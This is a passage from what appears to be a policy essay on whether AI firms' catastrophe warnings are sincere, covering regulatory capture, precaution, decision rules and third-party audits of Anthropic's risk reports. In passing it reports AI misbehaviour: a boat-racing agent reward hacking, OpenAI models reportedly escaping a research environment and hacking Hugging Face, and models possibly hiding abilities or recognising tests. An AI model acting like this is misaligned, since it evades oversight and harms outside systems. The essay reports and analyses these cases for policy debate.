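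OpenAI's later conduct does not fit the licensing theory well. The company opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. If licensing was a plan to lock in OpenAI's lead, the company dropped it within two years. A critic could answer that OpenAI found that light rules suited it better, which may be true. But then its warnings no longer supported its lobbying, because it was still describing the technology as dangerous while resisting the rules that the warnings were supposedly meant to secure.

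### Sacks against Anthropic

The next target was Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, published a speech in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025) comparing humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that with AI the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He recalled a 2016 experiment in which an AI system learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles through the same target, setting the boat on fire each time, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought that current language models still had this problem and were beginning to help build their successors.

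David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark's speech gives Sacks only limited support. Clark suggested ways for the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. Sacks could instead have quoted Clark's remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". That sounds like someone thinking about political opportunity, although Clark said the policies should come from listening to the public's worries.

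The dispute seems to have been mostly about SB 53, California's law on frontier models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic had asked for duties that would apply to it but not to a new startup. Sacks could make a better argument that if fifty states pass fifty different laws, a company with a large legal department will cope better than one with ten employees. But Clark said that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because federal lawmakers had failed to act, and a single federal law would solve that problem.

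Few of the others who joined in were neutral. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to impose rules on the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks is also a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies. Amodei answered with a statement about "inaccurate claims", saying he agreed with Vice President Vance that government should encourage AI's helpful uses and minimise the harmful ones.

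### The challenge to slow down and ask for nothing

By September 2026 people inside the companies were asking for more than disclosure. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He also called for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could coordinate the slowdown.

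Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to what they wanted in exchange. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product.

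This is a fair test of sincerity for steps a company can take alone. A developer that thinks its next model is too dangerous to train can decide not to train it. If it keeps training while asking Congress for a new agency, a sceptic may reasonably wonder how seriously it takes the danger.

The test is much less fair for a slowdown that works only if rivals join. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence, and another developer, perhaps a less careful one, builds the dangerous model anyway. Lawfare quotes one leading developer's promise to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", and argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages this kind of cooperation. Sacks's own suggestion faces the same problem, because he wants competitors to agree not to make a product, and antitrust law exists to police that sort of agreement.

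The companies may still be asking for more than they need. ProMarket notes that firms can already ask the US Department of Justice for its view on whether a planned collaboration is legal. They don't need a general exemption to submit a narrow agreement about pausing training runs. A refusal would greatly strengthen their case for changing the law, and critics would have a stronger case against any company that never applied.

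Sacks also accepted some regulation. 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with Bloomberg, says that he agreed with Lina Khan, the former antitrust official, that AI companies should face lawsuits over unsafe products. He was also open to transparency and auditing standards as long as the auditors had no ties to the companies. Constantin reports that Sacks had questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, so the two sides might agree on audits but disagree about who should conduct them.

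Sacks was less careful about Coxon. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". That accusation needs the same kind of evidence as a charge of manufactured doubt, and convenient timing isn't enough for either.

### The left's case for ordinary law

Critics on the left share Sacks's dislike of special treatment for AI companies, but many of them want stricter law. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies' requests would all take AI out of the legal system that governs everyone else. They have asked for permission to collude, for a regulator that deals only with AI, and for federal law to override state law.

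Teachout gives three explanations. The companies grew out of an internet industry that has had broad immunity from lawsuits for thirty years. Their staff know a lot about forecasting and threat models but little about law. And their investors could gain enormously, because new regulators are easier to control than old courts. Only the last explanation involves bad faith, and Teachout's argument doesn't depend on the warnings being false. She thinks that if the products may cause mass destruction, this is the worst moment to weaken the laws against dangerous products. She wants many state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to enforce those laws, so that a company that captured one federal agency would still face the other enforcers.

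Teachout's argument has two weak points. She attributes the requests to "AI companies" in general, but the companies have disagreed about them. Nolan reports that in 2025 Anthropic repeatedly opposed the federal plan to block state AI laws for a decade. Teachout also expects the threat of liability to stop dangerous products before anyone builds them, because she thinks investors won't fund a company whose chief executive says its product might destroy civilisation. But investors have funded Anthropic, and Kahn reports that they valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, long after Amodei's warnings had become public.

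One reason may be that liability is limited, since a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody can collect damages after extinction. Courts can therefore do much more to deter companies from releasing a chatbot that gives bad medical advice than from risking the loss of control that Coxon fears. Teachout accepts that regulators and further safety laws have a role, so she could answer that liability is a foundation for them. Europe will provide some evidence on part of this from December 9, 2026, when, as Constantin explains, it starts treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

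In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) describe a "mass panic" after Coxon's resignation. They suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be money, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend investors' funds so quickly. An agreed pause would let both companies cut their spending without falling behind each other. Wimbish and Dayen also see the start of a cartel in plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an organisation that would set standards for its own members.

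The financial motive is possible but fits Anthropic poorly. Kahn reports that the company's annual revenue pace has grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, and that it reportedly made an adjusted operating profit in its latest quarter. Altman's decision in September to postpone a public share sale on safety grounds also doesn't look like the obvious choice for a company short of cash, unless he expected the sale to go badly. The worry about self-regulation is easier to support. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

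### Did the companies invent the fear?

Scott Alexander thinks all these theories are "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plot would be very stupid.

He supports his first point with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. He says that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

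That majority is a little surprising given the previous round of the same survey. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the plainest question about extinction or severe disempowerment drew a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. Fewer than half of them can have said 10% or more, so a majority on the same question a year later would mean that many answers had changed. But the 2023 survey asked the question in several ways, and a version about humans failing to control AI had a median of 10%. Alexander doesn't say which version his figure comes from, so "over half" isn't evidence that researchers had become more worried.

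His argument can still hold with the lower number, because even a median of 5% is far more than one would expect if the danger were a marketing invention. Sandkühler and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that only frightened people filled in the survey. Self-selection can matter a great deal. At a Harvard event about AI and extinction, the audience's median estimate was about 50% before the event began. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

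These surveys are better evidence of who is worried than of how large the danger is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people who are highly skilled in machine learning know little about the core ideas of AI safety. The term "unaffiliated" also needs some care, because many computer-science academics have ties to large technology companies. Still, it's hard to see how a professor who once received a Google grant would benefit if OpenAI were granted a licence.

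Some of Alexander's examples are stronger than others. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern AI, was affiliated with a major AI company when they began campaigning in 2023. That's wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until he left that year to speak freely, as Alexander mentions. Hinton's departure still supports Alexander's argument, since he gave up the job that might have biased him. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions, which would make his resignation expensive to orchestrate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near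 term".

Alexander supports his second point with documents. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a recorded debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about how to deal with superintelligence. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said he feared that companies would race one another and neglect safety, and hoped that someone could make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman also called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

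This refutes the idea that Amodei made up his fear to sell Claude. It also shows that he wanted cooperation between AI companies nine years before Sacks called it a cartel. But the same history shows the risk of generalising from one man's sincerity. Hedley recalled that when he presented the plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. A company can employ people with both attitudes, and its lobbying may reflect whichever attitude prevails that year.

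Later events give some support to Alexander's third point, that the plot would be stupid. Anthropic's warnings drew hostility from the White House and complaints from investors, and strengthened demands for laws that would bind the company first. A company looking for government favours could have found a less damaging way to get them. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and this one might look less foolish to an executive who expected regulation anyway and wanted to help write it.

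### What the proposed rules would do to rivals

In August 2026, Kahn reports, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most capable models.

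This claim is more useful than one about motives because anyone can check it by reading the bills. The thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 support it for small startups, but they give less protection to a company just behind the leaders. If compliance cost every covered developer $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of revenue from a developer with $60 billion and 4% from one that had just passed $500 million. The exemption therefore protects firms too small to threaten the leaders, but leaves the largest burden, relative to revenue, on firms that are about to threaten them.

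Sacks fears an approval process more than the paperwork. He calls Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and says that models would wait in line for testing while China moved ahead. A queue could help incumbents even if officials treated every applicant equally. It would delay Anthropic too, but a company with a popular model on the market can keep selling it during the wait, while a newcomer has nothing to sell.

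Kahn replies that food safety rules haven't stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants, even though large chains can comply more easily. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than developing a frontier model. Amodei rightly says that the cost of computing concentrates the industry by itself. Regulation therefore can't be the main reason there are so few frontier developers, but losing one matters more when there are so few.

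For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States. The experts mainly feared that it would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems government pays attention to, 13 mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics.

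The sample is small, and the interviews record informed opinion rather than proven cases. Still, they suggest that Andreessen's theory is incomplete. A company can capture policy by getting either a heavy rule that its rivals can't afford or a light rule that changes nothing. A developer might use a warning about catastrophe to justify a licensing requirement, or to present its own voluntary safety policy as the responsible alternative to a law.

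### Sincere warnings and useful ones

Reed Albergotti, a longtime technology journalist, believes that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". His article *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) also describes an objection from Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous. Shapira agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but says the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can manage. If the most worried people in the industry are willing to build the technology, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too.

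Sincere people can also produce regulatory capture without planning to. A safety team might spend two years writing a testing procedure it believes in, then recommend that procedure when a legislator asks what the law should require. The company's lobbyists would happily agree, because the company has already paid for the procedure, while rivals would have to hire a similar team or redesign their tests. Nobody would have lied, and the procedure might even be a good one. But the law would favour the company, and the team's sincerity would have made its recommendation more persuasive.

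A warning can be true even if it serves the company that gives it. In July 2026, as Kahn reports, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for describing the episode as it did, but whether the models broke into Hugging Face's systems is a question of fact, and Hugging Face was in a position to know the answer. A legislator can believe the report and still reject any rule OpenAI recommends.

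## The case that not knowing is a reason for precaution

Even if a government trusted nobody's motives and accepted that nobody can reliably estimate the risk, it would still have to choose rules for the models that companies are training now. Advocates of precaution argue that not knowing the risk should make it more careful. If a harm could be irreversible and nobody can show that it is unlikely, a government that waits for proof may act too late to prevent it.

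This argument is a form of the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. The strong version places the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Newsom accepted something like the weak version when he wrote in his SB 1047 veto message that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The strong version would keep a frontier model off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe, and far fewer people accept that.

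### When waiting pays

Sceptics want to wait before regulating AI, while advocates of precaution want to wait before building or releasing it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why delaying an irreversible step can be worthwhile, and their reasoning also applies to AI.

Suppose a new model would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for two years, with a 5% chance that releasing it causes a disaster costing $300 billion. Releasing it now is worth $5 billion on average, which is $20 billion of benefits minus $15 billion of expected damage. If a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, a developer that waits loses the first year's benefits but releases the model only if it is safe. That gives a 95% chance of $10 billion in benefits, worth $9.5 billion on average. Waiting is better, even though the expected benefits of immediate release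 exceed the expected damage.

The result assumes that nobody can undo the disaster and that testing works. If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and repair the damage cheaply, releasing it might be the best way to learn. If the developer learns nothing from a year of testing, it still faces $15 billion of expected damage but has only $10 billion of benefits left, so it never releases the model and gives up $5 billion. A pause is therefore worth little unless people learn something during it.

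### The letters of 2023

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Gebru and colleagues criticised, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause covering all systems more powerful than GPT-4. It took the strong version of precaution, arguing that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. It based part of its case on ignorance, warning that not even the creators of these systems could understand or reliably control them. Bengio signed the letter, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

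The open letter's request was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause wouldn't stop AI research in general or the use of products already on sale.

No major developer paused. Companies went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4, and none of those models caused a catastrophe, so a halt at GPT-4's level wouldn't have prevented one. The letter's supporters can reply that nobody could have known this in advance. But six months would almost certainly have been too short for developers to agree on safety protocols that would justify confidence in their systems, as the signatories wanted. More than three years later, independent evaluators still find the evidence for such confidence inadequate.

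In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It was easier to sign because it included no probability or policy. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% and wanted only more research money could fully agree with it. The statement therefore supports the weak version of precaution but is poor evidence that its signatories wanted the strong one.

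A later letter from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. Scientific consensus is a much higher bar than a developer's confidence, and under deep uncertainty it might never form, which would make the ban permanent.

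Critics compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. They argue that if a large enough imagined loss can justify anything, whoever imagines the worst loss gets to decide policy. Bengio answered in a 2024 essay that the comparison fails because the probabilities that researchers give for an AI catastrophe aren't tiny. His answer is only as good as those estimates, which reflect what the researchers believe. But critics who make the comparison are also claiming to know that the probability is tiny, and nobody has a method for showing that either.

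### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's more recent argument is about timing. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, he said the gap between the pace of AI and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" remained a critical challenge, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. People can accept this argument without believing that a catastrophe is likely.

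AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the evidence dilemma. To test whether a model helps novices to grow a virus, for example, researchers have to recruit volunteers, find a laboratory, run the trial for weeks or months, and analyse the results. By the time they publish, the developer has probably replaced the model, and a legislator can learn little about its successor from a reassuring result.

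Measuring models' abilities can also get harder as the models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review of public models by the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion about the abilities that matter for automating AI research. One reason is that tests become saturated, meaning that models solve nearly every task and the tests can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Uncertainty can therefore grow without anyone exaggerating it, which complicates accusations of manufactured doubt.

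Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of the report's advisory panel, so the dilemma isn't just a campaigners' slogan. People who cite it in favour of precaution often mention the danger of acting too late but leave out the other half, the danger of entrenching a bad rule. A common reply is that a legislature can repeal a bad rule but can't reverse a catastrophe. That is true of extinction, but it makes repeal sound easier than it is. For example, the federal board that kept new long-distance airlines out of the American market lasted forty years.

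### Dangers that companies could not rule out

The clearest examples of precaution in practice come from the developers. Anthropic added filters and tighter security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon but, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent the same way, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm.

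Both companies put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. "We can't rule it out" was informative here because the same kind of testing had cleared earlier models. It would be much less informative about the model if the tests were saturated, because every later model would then fail to clear them, whatever the real danger.

Some supporting evidence has since appeared. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's public reply to a critic in October 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure marginal risk, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. This is a company's account of its own data. If it is accurate, the filters were in place when someone tried to get past them, and a company that had waited for proof might have acted too late.

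Amodei counted the biological safeguards among the precautions that had been commercially expensive. They also didn't work as well as Anthropic thought. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A safeguard can make people overconfident, especially if they adopted it before they had a good way to check it.

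### Low risk, weak evidence

That disclosure came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues over 186 pages that the danger from its models was low. Its case on misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds. The report also lists ways this could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities, or recognising tests more often, than the company believes. Anthropic raised its rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

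METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

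A zoo might similarly tell visitors that they are safe because the tiger is still a cub. That may be true, but the cub is growing, and its small size is no evidence that the fence works. After reading METR's review, a policymaker who acts on best guesses could allow the models, while one who wants the danger ruled out could refuse.

The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

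METR (2026) had found a similar gap in May, when it examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about use of the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what it learned after the model's release, including from its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

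A sceptic can fairly point out that Anthropic seems to have been right both times. An advocate of precaution would object that an outside reviewer could accept the safety case only after the public already had the model. In that order, an unsafe model could reach the public before an outside reviewer found the problem.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has applied the precautionary argument to something it hadn't yet observed. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet it by making two years' worth of normal progress in one year, as long as AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" this doubling. On November 10, in documents for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the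 threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it, so a company that waits for the benchmark makes its safety decisions late. Anthropic warned in its first filing, on October 26, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

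The observed figures were also close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unpublished version of the report that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. With measurements this rough, it would be odd for safety plans to depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

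Outsiders can't check the expectation, though. Zinner notes that the filing names no future models and gives neither the size nor the date of the expected speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The motive for disclosing the expectation is also hard to judge, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating.

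Meeting the threshold also requires less than one might expect. Zinner lists plans for recording critical development work, better security and more systematic testing, none of which stops development. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them alone. This is a weak form of precaution, and a sceptic who dislikes bans has little reason to object to it.

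### Who gains from doubt under two rules

Whether someone benefits from exaggerating uncertainty depends on the rule for turning estimates into decisions. Suppose a government will tolerate at most, say, a 1% chance of catastrophe from a model. Experts give the government a range of estimates, which it could use in two ways. Rule A restricts the model only if the whole range lies above 1%. Rule B permits release only if the whole range lies below 1%.

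| Estimated range | Under Rule A | Under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | Restricted | Blocked |
| 0.2% to 0.5% | Unrestricted | Released |
| 0.1% to 20% | Unrestricted | Blocked |

The two rules agree when the range is narrow but disagree when it is wide, so developers gain from exaggerating doubt under Rule A and their opponents gain from it under Rule B. If the honest range is 2% to 4%, a developer under Rule A can escape restriction by persuading the government that the truth might be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. It doesn't have to argue that the model is safe, and can even concede that the danger might be far greater than anyone had thought. If the honest range is 0.2% to 0.5%, an opponent of the model can use the same wide range under Rule B to block its release.

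The rules also determine who pays for research. Under Rule A, people who fear the model need evidence to raise the bottom of the range, but the developer has most of that evidence and gains by keeping it private. Under Rule B, the developer needs evidence to lower the top of the range, so it has a reason to test its model and publish the results. This is a practical reason to put the burden of proof on the side that can get the evidence most cheaply.

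A government could avoid both problems by using a central estimate, but people would then argue about how to calculate it. The arithmetic average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 1.4%. Both exceed the limit here, but they change by very different amounts when someone pushes one of the estimates up or down.

The arithmetic average is right if the government thinks one of the two figures is correct and considers them equally likely. This average depends almost entirely on the higher figure. Even a government that was 95% sure of the lower one would get an average of about 1.1%, still over the limit. Opponents of a model therefore gain by finding one credible expert who gives a very high figure.

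The geometric mean treats the two figures as equally distant in ratio, since 1.4% is about fourteen times the lower and a fourteenth of the higher. It is more sensitive to changes in the lower figure. Hardly anyone could say what evidence separates 0.1% from 0.04%, but if a developer can lower the bottom of the range from the first to the second, the mean falls to about 0.9% and the model passes.

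The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is about 10% and the geometric mean about 1.5%, so if the tolerable limit were 5%, the choice of average would determine whether the risk was acceptable.

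### Precaution against precaution

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of precaution gives no guidance because regulating creates risks too. A government that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. If uncertain harm is enough to forbid an action, the government can neither approve the drug nor refuse it. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on one of the dangers.

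Pausing AI development could delay medical treatments or better defences against hackers, and licensing it could concentrate power in a few companies and the state. Advocates of precaution often reply that delay is temporary while extinction is permanent, but the death of a patient waiting for a treatment is also permanent. Extinction differs in scale, and weighing it against smaller harms requires the probability estimates that are missing.

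Suppose a six-month pause in AI development delays treatments that would have saved a million lives a year, so 500,000 more people die. To save as many people on average, the pause would have to reduce the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by about 0.006 percentage points. It could easily do that if the risk is several per cent and the pause produces useful safety work, but it would be hard if nobody learned anything during the pause. Nobody can measure the reduction, so a government that favours precaution still has to estimate it.

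In later work, Sunstein defended a narrower precautionary principle for harms that are both irreversible and catastrophic. Under it, a government should pay extra to keep its options open, while taking into account the precaution's own costs and risks. This principle fits biological filters and security rules better than an indefinite ban, which might itself be very hard to reverse.

### Losing the race

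The objection politicians raise most often is that if American developers stop, a Chinese company will build the dangerous model anyway, and the United States will have lost its lead without making anyone safer.

Whether a careful developer lowers the risk of catastrophe by stopping depends on how rivals respond and how careful they are. Suppose the risk is 4% if the developer carries on. If it stops, there is a 90% chance that a less careful rival builds the same thing, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, so stopping raises the risk to 4.5%. If stopping also halves the chance that the rival builds it, to 45%, the risk falls to 2.25%. The figures about rivals are as uncertain as the risk of catastrophe, so someone who calls forecasts of catastrophe speculative but states as fact what Beijing will do in three years is doubting selectively.

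The objection is weaker against modest measures. A developer that is six months ahead can spend two months on testing and still be ahead, and process regulation takes less time than that. The objection is also weaker if the danger is loss of control, because an AI system that escaped an American developer would be no better for Americans than one that escaped a Chinese developer.

Companies make the same argument about one another. Mowshowitz lists a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including that it dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and that it said "you can't do safety from second place". The earlier commitments resembled Rule B. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and argued that a company at the frontier has far more power to raise industry standards. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded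 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

A month later it partly did so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures keep up. Amodei also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted this. A limited pause was evidently possible without an agreement, though a company can delay for six weeks more easily than for a year.

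### Rewarding whoever narrows the range

Anyone can describe another way a model might cause a disaster, and nobody can rule them all out, so Rule B could block any model forever. One remedy is to count a scenario only if its supporters can describe the steps and name a test that could have counted against it. The biological concerns about Claude Opus 4 would meet this standard. The drawback is that it would exclude the claim that a model might have an unknown ability no test could reveal, and a model that hides its abilities is one of the things safety researchers fear most.

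Another remedy is to reward whoever narrows the range of estimated risk. A developer might begin with a limited release to selected users and be allowed a wider one as the evidence improves, which would give it a reason to produce evidence rather than withhold it. But rewarding narrow ranges alone would encourage false precision, because a developer could claim without evidence that the risk was between 0.2% and 0.3%.

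The interval score, which the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described in 2007, adds the width of a forecaster's range to a penalty if the truth falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the penalty is twenty times the size of the miss. Suppose a developer predicts that between 2% and 6% of attacks will get past its filters, while a more cautious evaluator predicts 1% to 15%. If the true figure is 5%, the developer scores 4 and the evaluator 14. If it is 10%, the evaluator still scores 14, but the developer scores 84, which is 4 for the width and 80 for the miss.

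Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, because no forecaster would survive to be rewarded for a correct prediction. The method works for things people can measure within months, such as how often filters fail or how much a model helps novices. Forecasters' records on those questions would give a government some reason to trust one forecaster's range over another's, though skill at predicting filter failures may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

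The remaining difficulty is deciding who sets the range. The developer and its opponents would each push it in the direction that helps their side, so the task should go to someone who gains from neither answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an early attempt at this. The company has given a METR team access like that of its employees, to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

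METR's work in the autumn of 2026 gave outsiders access to evidence that the public couldn't see, and they disagreed with Anthropic in print. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A rule that rewards narrower ranges would therefore still need a default for when honest evaluators can't narrow them. A legislature could set a temporary default, such as limited release for a year, which would lapse unless officials gave reasons for renewing it. Developers might wait out the year, so the law would also have to make them cooperate with the evaluators in the meantime.

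## Whether claims of AI catastrophe can be tested

A government that asks people to name a test for their scenario assumes that one exists, which many sceptics doubt. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was, and other critics have since called the case for catastrophe unfalsifiable.

### Four complaints in one word

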